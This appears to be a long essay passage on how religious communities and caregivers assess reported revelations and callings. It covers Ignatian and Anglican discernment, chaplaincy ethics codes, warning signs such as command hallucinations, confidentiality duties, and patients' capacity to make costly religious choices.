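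Nobody can measure how accurate these procedures are, because there is no independent record of whom God has called. Researchers could still find out whether people who waited and consulted others regretted their decisions less.

### One calling, two procedures

Suppose Ruth is a 41-year-old accountant with a husband, two children and a mortgage. During a service at her Anglican church, she hears the words "Feed my sheep." She takes this as a call to the priesthood and wants to quit her job the next morning.

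Some Anglicans make Ignatian retreats, so Ruth could begin with Ignatius's procedure. Her director would first warn her against making any promise or handing in her notice while she is elated. The director would then ask how sure she is. Ruth felt certain on Sunday but has doubted it since, so her case is not like St Paul's, and she needs to observe herself over time.

For several weeks she notes what happens when she imagines being a priest. Thinking about visiting the sick leaves her peaceful for days, while thoughts of resigning are exciting but come mostly after quarrels with her manager and end in fantasies of telling him what she thinks of him. She lists the advantages and disadvantages of seeking ordination and of remaining a lay member of her church. She also imagines advising a stranger in her position, and decides she would tell them to apply but keep their job for now. She prays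 about this decision, remains at peace with it and contacts her director of ordinands.

The selection process begins with the same report of a calling but collects different evidence. Over the following year, Ruth discusses her family, finances and faith with the director of ordinands, who also reads references from people who know her. At the two-day panel, she describes her calling clearly, but in the group exercise she talks over two quieter candidates and sticks to her plan after new information has made it unworkable. Her written reflection doesn't mention either problem. The advisers judge her not yet ready, and the bishop agrees.

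Ruth's decision to offer herself for ordination is compatible with the church's decision not to train her yet. Her retreat director and the panel both relied on her account of what happened in prayer, but only the panel saw how she behaved in a group. Neither procedure established whether God spoke on that Sunday, but the retreat director's warning kept her from resigning before she had applied.

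A clearness committee might have changed the outcome. Its members could have asked Ruth what she hoped would change when she left her job, and she might have noticed her anger at her manager. They could not have told her that she talked over people, because members may not offer opinions.

### Does discernment protect those in charge?

Critics can argue that these procedures mostly protect institutions. The Vatican counts obedience to church authority in a visionary's favour, so a visionary who says the bishop is corrupt starts at a disadvantage. Ignatius of Loyola went further, writing that a believer should be ready to accept that what looks white is black if the Church decides so.

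Lovell heard related complaints from candidates. Some, particularly those from informal evangelical churches, felt pressure to say the "right" things about priesthood. A Black candidate, Philippa, wanted to discuss how Africa's colonial past affected her calling to the Church of England, but feared it would count against her. Another candidate described repeated questions about a divorce twenty years earlier as almost a form of abuse. Lovell now oversees selection in part of London, so she had little professional reason to exaggerate the problem.

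Defenders can reply that a community is entitled to decide who will lead it or speak in its name. A bishop who declines to ordain Ruth has not forbidden her to pray, help her neighbours or join another church. This is a good defence of the community's power to refuse someone a role, but it does not justify treating obedience as evidence of where a message came from, because a true message might require disobedience.

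The history of reform supports this worry. Ignatius spent weeks in jail in Spain in 1527 while church authorities investigated his teaching, including an early version of the *Exercises*. Pope Paul III approved the book 21 years later. Quakers in Pennsylvania disowned Benjamin Lay in 1738 after his fierce protests against Friends who kept slaves, and their Yearly Meeting did not bar members from owning slaves until 1776.

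Quakers now acknowledge that a group can be wrong to oppose a calling. *Quaker faith & practice* (section 13.10) quotes the historian William Charles Braithwaite, who wrote in 1909 that new truth starts with individuals more than with communities. He thought group guidance could control an individual's excesses but was very dangerous when it opposed a genuine concern, the Quaker term for a calling to act. The same passage asks both the individual and the meeting to consider that they may be mistaken.

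That advice is fair, but a meeting can't use it to tell whether someone is another Lay or another Nayler. Communities can reduce the damage by giving reasons for a refusal, allowing the person to return and letting them work unofficially in the meantime. They can also ask who would be harmed by waiting. If Ruth waits another year to train, the harm falls mostly on her, but when Pennsylvania's Quakers waited, enslaved people suffered.

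Some communities are too willing to accept a claimed revelation or calling. In 1656 Nayler rode into Bristol while companions sang praises before him, in imitation of Jesus entering Jerusalem. Other people had judged his calling, but they were his admirers. A closed group can likewise agree that its leader is humble, that his teaching is sound and that his followers' lives have improved, because he has taught them what "humble", "sound" and "improved" mean.

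The best safeguard is to bring in people who don't depend on the leader. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith requires investigators with no ties to the case and must approve the bishop's conclusion. Anglican candidates meet advisers from outside their parish. But these people still belong to the same church and may share its interest in avoiding scandal. An allegation of abuse or a plan to hurt someone needs to go to the police or another outside authority, whatever the community has concluded about the revelation.

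## Limits on a caregiver's spiritual authority

The leader of a closed group has obvious power over a follower who reports a revelation. Chaplains, therapists and spiritual directors have some of the same power, even in a single conversation, and their professions' codes of ethics limit how they may use it.

### Why people are easy to influence after a revelation

A person who believes God has spoken to them usually has no way to check, so other people's reactions matter a great deal. If a hospital chaplain says "I think that was God", the patient may hear a ruling from someone who speaks for religion, whereas the same words from a friend are one person's opinion. The patient may also be elated or frightened, and hoping somebody will tell them what to do next.

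Illness adds to a chaplain's power over the person in their care. The *Health Care Chaplains Code of Conduct* (2005), an earlier code from three British chaplains' associations (AHPCC, CHCC and SACH), gives the fullest explanation. Hospital patients are often vulnerable, and chaplains deal with "fragile, intimate and sacred aspects" of their lives. The care usually begins without an explicit agreement about what the chaplain will do, and a chaplain who helps someone may also be meeting a need of their own. The associations concluded that the relationship has an "intrinsic imbalance of power". A chaplain can misuse that power by dismissing a reported revelation as well as by endorsing it. The associations argued from professional experience and cited no research on how far a chaplain's opinion sways patients.

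### The wording of the codes

Six chaplaincy and counselling organisations in the United States and Canada, with more than 10,000 members between them, affirmed the Council on Collaboration's *Common Code of Ethics for Chaplains, Pastoral Counselors, Pastoral Educators and Students* (2004). The Association of Professional Chaplains' *Common Qualifications and Competencies* still lists it among the profession's basic documents.

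Hospital chaplains on the UK's voluntary register must follow the *Code of Conduct for Healthcare Chaplains* (2024) from the UK Board of Healthcare Chaplaincy (UKBHC). The board changed its name in June 2026, so the Professional Standards Authority's page about its register is now titled *Council of Professional Chaplains and Pastoral Carers*.

Spiritual Directors International's *Guidelines for Ethical Conduct* (2018) are gentler. The organisation wrote them "to inspire" its members and invites communities to adapt them.

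| Subject | Council on Collaboration | UKBHC | Spiritual Directors International |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caregiver's beliefs | Do not impose them | Do not proselytise; accept decisions that go against them | Respect the other person's conscience and theology |
| Prayer and ritual | No specific rule | Only with consent, and in line with the person's own beliefs | Draw "appropriately" on the practices of spiritual communities |
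| Second roles in the person's life | Keep relationships professional only | Avoid them "whenever possible" | Recognise and address the difficulties |
| Power | Do not exploit the imbalance | Recognise and address spiritual abuse | Do not exploit the imbalance |
| Supervision | Seek advice when it serves the client | Regular supervision | Regular supervision by peers or a mentor |

In 2005, the British associations classed proselytism, or trying to convert someone, as spiritual abuse. UKBHC now lists it among behaviours that may make people uncomfortable, alongside inappropriate touch and intrusive comments, and uses "spiritual abuse" for a continuing pattern of coercive control in a religious setting. The newer definition fits a domineering religious leader better, but a single conversation after a revelation can also do harm. If a Hindu patient has seen a figure of light and a chaplain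 tells her it was Jesus, the chaplain has imposed an interpretation on her experience.

The ban on imposing beliefs covers more than seeking converts. The Association of Professional Chaplains' *Code of Ethics* (2000) applies it to "doctrinal positions" and "spiritual practices", so a chaplain could break it by starting to pray aloud over a patient who hadn't asked. This wording doesn't stop a chaplain from answering a patient who asks about the chaplain's own beliefs.

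Psychiatrists' religious beliefs can also influence the advice they give patients. In a survey of Christian psychiatrists in the United States, published by Marc Galanter and colleagues in 1991, respondents as a group thought the Bible and prayer worked better than medication or psychotherapy for some conditions. About half let their Christian views on sexuality influence their advice to Christian patients, and about a third did so with other patients. The American Psychiatric Association had told its members in 1990 not to impose religious or antireligious beliefs on patients.

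The association's ethics committee wrote a resource document on religion to help psychiatrists with harder questions, such as whether to pray with a patient who asks, whether to advertise themselves as Christian, Jewish or Muslim, and when to refer someone to a pastor or rabbi. PsychiatryOnline's *Ethics Document Offers Guidance on Religious/Spiritual Issues in Care* describes the version before the 2021 one as a roadmap that doesn't prescribe answers, so psychiatrists have more discretion here than British chaplains do.

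Self-disclosure (talking about one's own life or beliefs) gets surprisingly little attention. The British associations told chaplains in 2005 to keep clear boundaries around it. The Council on Collaboration uses almost the same words, but only about supervisors and their students. UKBHC has dropped the term and tells chaplains not to misrepresent their role or worldview. That is probably a better rule when a patient reports a revelation, because the patient may reasonably want to know what the chaplain believes. But a chaplain who responds with a long account of their own calling moves the conversation away from the patient's.

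In a dual relationship, the caregiver has a second role in the person's life, such as friend, employer or pastor. Suppose Ruth, the accountant who felt called to the priesthood, also kept her church's accounts and chose her vicar as her spiritual director. If she left for training, the vicar would have to find a new treasurer. He might still give her good advice, but neither of them could be sure that his convenience hadn't influenced it.

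Supervision helps with conflicts like this. A supervisor might ask why a chaplain visits one visionary patient three times as often as any other patient. Spiritual Directors International also expects directors to have a spiritual director of their own. But supervisors usually hear only the caregiver's side, so they can miss whatever the caregiver leaves out.

### Complaints

Under UKBHC's *Complaints and Concerns Procedure* (2025), patients, relatives, colleagues and members of the public can complain in writing about a registered chaplain. The professional conduct lead and two board members decide whether to investigate. If they do, trained investigators interview those involved and may consult a senior member of the chaplain's faith or belief group. The process normally takes 8 to 12 weeks. Outcomes range from no action to removal from the register.

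The procedure gives many examples of misconduct, from poor timekeeping to theft and sexual misconduct, but does not mention proselytising or spiritual abuse. The list is open-ended, so a patient could still complain that a chaplain had encouraged a delusion, but would have to base the complaint on the code rather than on a listed example.

Removal from the register is also a limited penalty. UKBHC's *Fitness to Practice* explains that chaplains don't have to register and that removal alone doesn't stop anyone from working as a chaplain. "Chaplain" isn't a protected title in the UK either, according to UKBHC's *October Chair’s Share* (2025). The employer's power to dismiss a chaplain may matter more.

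The American arrangements are similar. The Council on Collaboration's *Principles for Processing Ethical Complaints* (2004) call for an impartial fact-finder, a chance for the accused to respond, and appeals on limited grounds. Members of the Association of Professional Chaplains must also report any complaint of unethical conduct brought against them in court, at work or in their church. The association can discipline them even for conduct unrelated to chaplaincy.

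Spiritual directors face much less of this. Spiritual Directors International does not certify individual directors, according to its *Portrait of a Spiritual Companion*, so it has no certificate to withdraw. AECSD, an Australian council of spiritual directors, writes in its *Code of Ethics for Spiritual Directors* (2019) that it can promote ethical guidelines but has no power to set up a complaints process, which it considers a regulator's job.

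In a chapter on ethics and boundaries in spiritual direction, Harborne reports that some directors fear "over-professionalization" and worry that direction will lose something essential. Their concern is reasonable, since few people want to sign a contract before talking about prayer. But a director who works alone from home, with no employer, is the caregiver whose mistakes others are least likely to notice.

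### A patient asks the chaplain to confirm a prophecy

A woman recovering from a heart attack tells the hospital chaplain that God has promised her that her estranged son will come home by Easter. "You're a minister," she says. "Is that from God?"

The rules on honesty are more useful here than the ban on imposing beliefs, because the woman already believes the prophecy and wants the chaplain to agree. UKBHC tells chaplains to describe their role accurately and to stay within what their faith or belief group has authorised them to do. A hospital job doesn't authorise anyone to certify prophecies, and in the Catholic Church that judgment belongs to bishops and the Vatican. If the chaplain agrees and the son stays away, the woman may blame herself, or lose her faith when she badly needs it.

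The chaplain's church may teach that prophecy ended with the apostles. Telling her that her message must therefore be false would impose that doctrine on her. The chaplain could instead say, "I can't tell you whether it's from God, but I hope he comes home too. Is there someone at your church you'd talk to about this?" This reply leaves open where the message came from and directs her to people who will still be around at Easter.

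If they belong to the same church, the chaplain can say more. UKBHC distinguishes spiritual care, which assumes no particular beliefs, from religious care, which takes place within shared ones. The chaplain could tell her that their church normally asks its elders to consider such messages. Either way, the chaplain has reason to ask what she plans to do, since she may have turned down a place in a rehabilitation unit to be at home when her son arrives.

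### A client asks an atheist therapist to pray

A man who thinks God is calling him to preach asks his therapist to pray with him before they discuss it, not knowing that she is an atheist.

If a caregiver makes up a prayer for a man who reports a calling, she misleads him about what she believes. She might also unintentionally endorse the calling, for example by thanking God for choosing him. If she tells him that prayer is only a way of calming himself, she imposes her own view on him. The American Psychiatric Association's 1990 guidelines would forbid a psychiatrist to do this.

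She could say, "I'm not religious, so I wouldn't be praying. But you're welcome to pray, and I'll sit quietly with you." This discloses only what his question requires. If she bowed her head and said nothing about her beliefs, he would probably assume she was praying too. Afterwards she can ask what he prayed for, which may tell her more about the calling than her first question would have. If he wants someone to pray with regularly, she can help him find a chaplain. UKBHC requires chaplains to make a similar referral when they personally object to a practice.

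Other therapists might reasonably refuse to allow any prayer in a session. Poole, Cook and Higgo, in *Psychiatrists, spirituality and religion*, agree that religion is a proper subject for assessment and treatment, but find "no clarity over therapeutic boundaries" despite several official statements. Two of them are atheists and the third is an Anglican priest, so the complaint comes from both believers and nonbelievers. Refusing to discuss the request at all is harder to defend. In a position statement for the Royal College of Psychiatrists, Cook warned against avoiding religion when a patient needs to talk about it.

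A Christian therapist may find the same request to pray together harder to handle well, because she could easily and sincerely say yes. Once they have prayed about the man's mission, he may struggle to hear her doubts about it as a therapist's. She can reduce this risk by letting him say the prayer, or by praying for wisdom and patience without mentioning the mission.

### A directee wants daily contact

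A man who sees a spiritual director once a month comes to believe that God wants him to found a religious community. He asks to meet weekly, then starts messaging the director every day. He has left his prayer group and stopped returning his sister's calls, and he tells the director that no one else understands.

Spiritual Directors International advises directors to agree on the length and frequency of sessions at the start, so they can refer back to that agreement later. Its guidelines also recommend spacing meetings appropriately but don't specify an interval. Patheos' *How Spiritual Directors Love Their Clients* notes that some directors are strict about contact between appointments while others "play it by ear".

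Daily contact is not always a problem. People on a thirty-day Ignatian retreat commonly see their director every day, but they go home when it ends. This man's requests have no end date, and he has cut himself off from everyone who might disagree with him. In its guidelines, Spiritual Directors International expects directors to respect a directee's ties to his communities. A director who enjoys being the man's only confidant is neglecting that duty, even if the man chose to leave the prayer group.

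The director should take the case to supervision promptly and not simply stop answering, because the man would then have nobody. The director could offer two extra meetings this month, explain that daily messages must stop, and ask what went wrong with the prayer group. Spiritual Directors International recommends asking people who have a therapist to tell the therapist about their spiritual direction. The director should also ask about sleep and spending, in case the man is becoming manic.

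### Is any caregiver neutral?

Critics can object that all these rules assume a neutrality that nobody has. NHS England's *NHS Chaplaincy* defines chaplaincy as care for people of all religions and beliefs or none. Its apparent neutrality is easy to defend only if one thinks that everyone has a spirituality and that Islam and Catholicism are particular versions of it. The Association of Professional Chaplains calls the spiritual dimension "an essential part" of a person's striving for health and meaning. An atheist patient may think she has no such dimension. A strict Calvinist may think that the truth of his beliefs matters and that their contribution to his wellbeing is beside the point.

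The codes contain other commitments too. Spiritual Directors International lists living in an ecologically sustainable way among a director's ethical responsibilities. Many people would approve of this moral position, but some religious communities would not have included it.

Some believers distrust the whole approach. Burke (2015), in *Can I Trust Spiritual Directors International?*, published a question from a Catholic who had seen the organisation recommended on a diocesan website and was uneasy that it included directors from Buddhism, Islam, Judaism and other traditions. To a Catholic who believes the Church has authority to judge revelations, a director who treats that authority as one option among many is not neutral.

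The rule against imposing beliefs is hardest on caregivers who think a great deal depends on conversion. An evangelical chaplain may sincerely believe that a dying patient's eternal fate is at stake, but her profession's code puts his freedom above what she considers his salvation and forbids her to press him.

Chaplains can reply that the codes restrict what caregivers do without requiring them to have no beliefs. Chaplains at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand openly acknowledge their Christian worldview in the university's *Code of Ethical Practice* (2026). UKBHC expects chaplains to work honestly from their own worldview, accept a refusal, and hand a patient over to a colleague when they can't in conscience provide what the patient wants. A Muslim patient can ask for a Muslim chaplain, and a patient who wants no chaplain can send one away.

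This is a good answer to the charge that chaplains push their beliefs on people. It doesn't make "spirituality for all" neutral, and the profession would do better to admit that it has chosen to put the patient's freedom first. British chaplaincy has struggled to decide how religious it is. When the Professional Standards Authority renewed the accreditation of UKBHC's register in January 2024, it told UKBHC to clarify whether chaplains must belong to an organised faith group. The code issued later that year also recognises belief groups such as humanists.

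Patients can limit a chaplain's spiritual authority in small ways. For example, if a man says he isn't spiritual and just wants to talk about the voice he heard, the chaplain can talk about the voice without telling him that this is spirituality too.

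## When a reported revelation puts someone at risk

Codes of ethics tell caregivers not to impose their beliefs, but caregivers sometimes have to act against what a person believes God wants. If a father says God has told him to drown his son, nobody should wait to act until a bishop or a psychiatrist works out where the command came from. Practitioners can act on what they are able to assess, which is risk, function and capacity. Risk is how likely someone is to come to serious harm, and how soon. Function is how well the person is eating, sleeping, working and caring for others. Capacity is the ability to understand the facts relevant to a particular decision, weigh them and communicate a choice.

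### Kant on Abraham

The philosopher Immanuel Kant defended a similar order of priorities when he discussed the biblical story in which God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, then stops him at the last moment. Nica (2017), in *Modern Perspectives on Faith*, quotes the reply Kant thought Abraham should have given: "That I ought not to kill my good son is quite certain." Kant's Abraham then tells the voice that he is not certain it is God, and never can be, even if it rings down from heaven.

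Kant thought people could never recognise God through their senses, because the senses show them only finite things. Palmquist and Rudisill (2009), in *Three Perspectives on Abraham's Defense against Kant's Charge of Immoral Conduct*, compare this to looking down a railway track. To someone standing between the rails, a track a thousand miles long looks the same as an endless one. A person who hears a majestic voice likewise can't tell whether it is infinite or just very impressive. But Kant believed that anyone can know by reason that killing an innocent child is wrong. He also held that God wants only what is good, so a command to do wrong can't be God's.

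This test can only rule a voice out, because a harmless or kind message might still come from the person's own mind. Kant applied the same reasoning to people with religious power. *What Did Abraham Actually Know?* (Bernard, 2015) notes that Kant discussed Abraham alongside an inquisitor who wants to put a heretic to death.

The narrator of Søren Kierkegaard's *Fear and Trembling* disagrees, arguing that faith can give someone an absolute duty to God that overrides ethics and that the person can't explain to anyone else. Nica also objects that God could hide a good purpose behind an apparently evil command. Either of them might be right about Abraham, but a bystander couldn't use their arguments, because without an explanation from Abraham the bystander would see only a man about to kill a boy.

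Kant's argument is much less helpful when following a message would mean a serious loss but wouldn't be clearly wrong. No moral law forbids a woman from giving away her savings, so a listener who is worried about her needs to ask about her capacity to make the decision and whether anyone is pressuring her.

### Signs that change the response

Several signs should make a listener stop exploring the experience and check whether everyone is safe, though none of them proves that the person is ill.

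- A command to harm someone. The listener should ask exactly what the voice wants, whether the person has obeyed it before, and whether they have a plan and the means to carry it out. A calm manner is not reassuring. *How to care for patients who have delusions with religious content* warns that patients who trust their delusions may look calm because they have already decided to act.
- Days without sleep. Many religions have all-night vigils, and one missed night is rarely an emergency. Someone who has barely slept for several days and feels no need to may be manic, and lost sleep can make mania worse.
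- Stopping food or medication. Religious fasts usually have an end, and many traditions excuse people who are sick. A person with type 1 diabetes who stops taking insulin can die within days. Stopping psychiatric medication is usually less immediately dangerous, but it can bring back an illness that had been under control.
- Neglected dependants. A child or a frail parent did not choose the revelation and may be unable to get help.
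- A sudden surrender of money or family. Many believers give generously or move away to serve God. Haste, secrecy and a recipient who is pressing for the money are more worrying than the amount.
- Terror or guilt. People who think they are damned or deserve punishment may hurt themselves. The guide for psychiatrists also treats it as a danger sign when a deluded patient keeps returning to a religious text about self-injury.
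- Coercion by a religious leader. A leader may threaten people with damnation, cut them off from relatives or use force. The listener should try to speak to the person alone.

A plan to kill, a missed insulin dose or an unfed child needs action the same day, usually through emergency services. A proposed gift of money may leave time for a few more conversations if the person agrees not to sign anything yet.

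*Religious delusions* (Sofou, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) reports that delusions that the patient or someone else is the Antichrist are fairly rare but are often accompanied by violence, mostly towards other people.

### What is known about commands

Psychiatrists use the term "command hallucinations" for voices that give orders. The survey by Cook and colleagues suggests that healthy people can hear such voices too. Most people who hear commands are not dangerous.

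Hallucinated voices that give commands are common in psychosis. *Clinical Correlates of Compliance, Appeasement and Resistance in Command Hallucinations* (Medas and Georgiades, 2026) reviews 56 studies of how patients respond to them. It cites an earlier review in which a median of 53% of psychiatric patients with auditory hallucinations heard commands, with a range of 18% to 89% across studies. In one study of people who heard commands, 48% had obeyed fully, 31% had partly obeyed to placate the voice, and 21% had resisted.

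Partial obedience can be dangerous too. One man who believed the devil was telling him to attack a member of staff slashed his own wrists instead, hoping to satisfy the voice.

Patients were more likely to obey voices they thought were kind, powerful or of higher rank than themselves. In two interview studies, they were also more likely to obey a voice they took to be God's, while the results for the devil's voice were mixed. Distress may therefore be an unreliable sign of danger, because a frightening voice may lead someone to seek help, while a voice they love and trust may be harder to refuse. Patients generally obeyed mild commands more often than dangerous ones.

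Hazell, Hasapopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Verbal Auditory Hallucinations*, looked for physical harm in the case notes of 208 voice hearers at a London service for early psychosis. The notes linked the voices to actual harm in 32.2% of cases. Self-neglect was the most common kind, affecting at least one patient in five. 14.4% had deliberately hurt themselves, and 7.7% had hurt someone else. The odds of self-harm were about 20 times higher among patients whose voices told them to hurt themselves, and 7 times higher among those who thought the voice was all-powerful. Patients whose voices gave violent commands had roughly six times the odds of harming another person.

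These ratios are probably too high. Hazell and colleagues counted only harm attributed to voices in the notes, which by itself makes a link with commands more likely. Staff may also have asked more about commands after a patient had hurt someone.

Older studies suggest a weaker link. *Suicide risk in schizophrenia* describes two in which patients who heard commands committed no more suicidal or violent acts than other patients. Many commands are trivial, and *A multi-centre, randomised controlled trial of cognitive therapy to prevent harmful compliance* cites a review in which only 48% were to do something harmful or dangerous. A listener can therefore learn much more from the content of a command than from its presence.

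Therapy can make people less likely to obey voices that command them to do harm. In a trial with 197 patients, therapists used cognitive therapy to weaken patients' belief that their voices had power over them. *The COMMAND trial of cognitive therapy to prevent harmful compliance* reports that this roughly halved harmful obedience over 18 months, although the true effect could plausibly have been much larger or quite small. The change in that belief explained the benefit. A chaplain can't replace this therapy but can ask, without having to decide whose voice it is, "Have you ever said no to the voice? What happened?"

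### Self-harm and delayed treatment in religious delusion

Borisova, Kopeyko and colleagues (2021), in *Delusional disorders with religious content*, studied hospital patients with schizophrenia in Moscow and found destructive behaviour in 47.1% of the 70 who had religious delusions. They gave no rate for the 155 patients with other delusions, so the figure doesn't show that religious content increases the danger. People ill enough to be in hospital are also more likely to have done something destructive.

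Some rare injuries have a clear link to religion. *Self-enucleation of the right eye by a 38-year-old woman* estimates that about 1 person in 30 million removes their own eye, and it quotes the verse in Matthew's Gospel about tearing out an eye that causes sin. The guide for psychiatrists cites a review of nine severe eye injuries in which four of the patients had religious delusions. Millions of Christians read that verse without harming themselves, so a listener should worry when someone takes it as a personal instruction rather than just quoting it.

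Delayed treatment is a more common problem. According to Sofou and colleagues, patients with religious delusions tend to go untreated for longer than patients with other delusions. Their families may be less alarmed or may try religious rituals first. Some patients refuse medication because they want to keep hearing God's voice. In one study that Medas and Georgiades reviewed, patients not taking antipsychotics had about five times the odds of obeying commands from their voices. The medication may have helped people resist, but people who trusted their voices may also have been more likely to stop taking it.

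In many countries, people see a religious leader or healer before a doctor:

| Place | People studied | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 232 patients with schizophrenia | 42% had seen a traditional or faith healer before seeking psychiatric care |
| Dilla, Ethiopia | Patients at a psychiatric service | 45.0% first went to a religious leader and 5.9% to a psychiatric service; 51.7% had delayed treatment |
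| Northern Malawi | 140 people with a first episode of psychosis | Referral by a healer was four times as likely as referral by a general practitioner to go with a delay of over six months |

The Egyptian and Malawian figures come from *Traditional and faith-based healthcare in the management of psychotic disorders in Africa*, and the Ethiopian ones from *Pathway to care and time to treatment among patients attending psychiatry service*. Religion is only part of the explanation. The Egyptian patients saw healers partly because of stigma, cost and distance, and in Malawi, referral by community volunteers was also associated with long delays. *Untreated Psychosis and Healthcare‐Seeking Behaviour in Pakistan* also lists stigma and a lack of mental health care in ordinary clinics as causes, along with spiritual explanations of illness.

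Pietkiewicz, Kłosińska and Tomalski interviewed four Polish Catholics with schizophrenia who thought they were possessed, for *Delusions of Possession and Religious Coping in Schizophrenia* (2021). Relatives, religious communities or the media had encouraged this belief, and all four sought spiritual help, which delayed their diagnosis and treatment. One of them, Greg, was taken by his mother to exorcists, who often restrained him with leather straps. Religion had also given the four some support and a sense of predictability, so a clinician who simply told them to stay away from church might have left them lonelier.

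Once patients with religious delusions do get treatment, they can respond as well as others, as Haddock found in *Religious beliefs and religious delusions*.

### The case of Mary

*The Human Element* (Kendagor, 2000) describes an evening when Solomon Kendagor, a hospital chaplain in East St. Louis, Illinois, noticed several teenagers crying around a bed in the emergency room. Their mother, whom he calls Mary, was making strange sounds and telling them to move away. She belonged to a religious group that Kendagor considered a cult, and she believed her children were evil and keeping her from God. She had stopped feeding them a few days earlier.

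Kendagor first got the children food with the hospital's help. He could see that they were hungry without persuading Mary that she was wrong about them or deciding whether she was ill.

He then turned to Mary. She thought anyone who disagreed with her was on the devil's side, so he asked how she had come to join the group and listened to her answer. He told her that her wish to follow God was good but did not endorse her belief about the children. She gradually began to treat him as a friend.

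Kendagor noticed that Mary was making herself unhappy by rejecting her children. He quietly asked why her experience was causing "so much turmoil in you and in your family" if it came from God. She broke down crying. He held her hand and told her to look at the lovely children God had given her, and she hugged them. The hospital admitted her to its psychiatric ward. When he visited two days later, she was smiling and hugged him.

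His question was gentle but not neutral, because it suggested that an experience from God should bring peace. Some traditions deny this, and Mary could have answered that prophets' families suffer. He asked only after he had earned her trust, and hospital staff were nearby in case she became more disturbed.

After the teenagers had been fed, somebody still had to find out who would look after them that night and whether they could safely live with Mary afterwards. Kendagor's article doesn't mention a report to child protection services, which a US hospital today would very probably have to make.

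Mary also received psychiatric care, so this one success can't show how much Kendagor's approach contributed. He warns that his principles won't suit every case.

### Confidentiality and the duty to protect

People are more likely to talk about frightening or embarrassing revelations if they expect privacy, so clinicians keep what patients tell them confidential. But they can share it with the patient's permission, and the law may require them to report child abuse or obey a court order. They may also need to disclose it when someone is in serious danger.

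The best-known US case about a therapist's duty to protect others began in 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they soon let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This could mean warning the intended victim or calling the police.

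Most US states now require or allow therapists to act when a patient puts someone at risk, though the details vary. British doctors may break confidentiality to protect others from death or serious harm. A religious motive does not remove the danger, so a therapist has as much reason to act when a patient says God wants his brother dead as when a patient threatens his brother out of jealousy.

All US states have some form of clergy privilege, which can prevent a court from making clergy testify about a confidential spiritual conversation. This is mainly a rule of evidence and doesn't generally stop a pastor from warning someone. States differ on whether clergy must report child abuse they learn about in confession. The Catholic Church forbids priests to reveal anything said in confession, even to save a life, but a priest can urge the person to get help or to repeat the threat outside confession.

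Clergy usually have less legal responsibility than therapists for preventing harm. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. The California Supreme Court ruled that the pastors had no legal duty to refer him to a professional, though a pastor can still have a strong moral duty to make such a referral.

Hospital chaplains may be ordained, but they also work for the hospital, talk to the treatment team and often write in patients' records, so a court might decide that clergy privilege doesn't cover a conversation that a patient thought was as private as confession. The Council on Collaboration's code allows chaplains to disclose confidential information for necessary treatment, for anyone's safety, with the client's permission or when the law requires it.

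A chaplain should explain the limits of confidentiality before the patient reveals something dangerous, perhaps by saying, "I'll keep this private unless I think you or someone else could get hurt." If the patient then describes a plan to kill his brother, the chaplain should tell the nurse or doctor in charge immediately. It's better to let the patient know about this disclosure, unless doing so would put someone in more danger. The chaplain needs to pass on the threat and the plan, but can leave out the patient's unrelated sins and doubts.

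### Referral between chaplains and clinicians

Mr. D, a 72-year-old Christian with schizophrenia, believed that evil spirits in his home had poisoned him, and he had tried to shoot them with his rifle. Two elders from his church prayed with him and encouraged him to go to hospital, where he told staff that the spirits were bulletproof. *How to care for patients who have delusions with religious content* reports that he improved on an antipsychotic and a sleeping pill. The hospital chaplain steered him away from asking why the spirits were punishing him and towards religious practices that helped him cope. This also improved his relationship with his psychiatrist.

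The elders' approach was good because it didn't make Mr. D choose between prayer and medicine. A chaplain who wants to refer someone can avoid forcing that choice by saying, "Whatever this is, you haven't slept since Sunday, and I'd like a doctor to help with that." If the chaplain goes along to the appointment, the person is less likely to feel handed over.

Clinicians can refer a patient to a chaplain when the patient fears damnation, refuses treatment on religious grounds or holds beliefs the clinician doesn't recognise. *A Chaplain's Guide to supporting patients who experience delusions and hallucinations* (Green, 2025) recommends involving a chaplain early in the assessment. Green, a chaplain in a British psychiatric hospital, says chaplains should not diagnose but can judge whether a belief makes sense within its religion, though someone from the patient's own community may be a better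 guide.

Evidence that these referrals improve patients' health is limited, and much of it consists of single cases like Mr. D's. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of a related arrangement in Nigeria and Ghana, published in 2020. Oye Gureje and colleagues had primary care workers visit traditional and faith healers and treat psychotic patients alongside them. After six months, these patients had clearly milder symptoms than patients who received the usual care. The programme included medication and training, so we can't credit the benefit to referral alone. But the trial does show that clinicians can work with healers without first persuading them to give up their spiritual explanations.

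*Traditional healers working with primary care and mental health for early intervention* is the protocol for a trial of a similar partnership for young people. According to the protocol, psychosis usually goes untreated for 125 weeks in low- and middle-income countries and 62.5 weeks in high-income ones.

### Costly choices by competent adults

People are entitled to make some religious choices that are dangerous or expensive. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because they believe the Bible forbids them. In 1979 a Canadian doctor gave blood to Georgette Malette, a badly injured and unconscious woman who was carrying a signed card refusing it. The transfusion may well have saved her life, but she sued, and a court awarded her 20,000 Canadian dollars. Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld the award in 1990.

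When a patient refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, her doctor should check that she understands she may die, can weigh this against her beliefs, and is speaking freely. It helps to see her without relatives or church elders in the room. If her refusal passes these checks, the doctor can offer alternatives and try to persuade her, but disagreeing with her theology doesn't entitle him to transfuse her. Parents have much less freedom to refuse for their children, and courts regularly authorise transfusions for young children over their parents' objections.

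Someone who takes a vow of poverty gives up money and independence, but Catholic religious orders don't usually let people do this quickly. A candidate spends at least a year as a novice, then normally takes temporary vows for at least three years before making a lifelong commitment. A man who wants to give his house to a preacher he met last week has had no such time to reconsider. A therapist could suggest that he wait a month and talk to a lawyer who doesn't know the preacher. If he has mental capacity and nobody is coercing him, he is still free to give the house away.

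Mental illness does not automatically remove this right. A man with paranoid schizophrenia, who believed he was a great doctor, refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot, although they thought he would probably die without the operation. In 1993 the High Court in London decided that he understood the risk and had made a clear choice. It barred the hospital from amputating without his written consent, and he survived and kept his foot.

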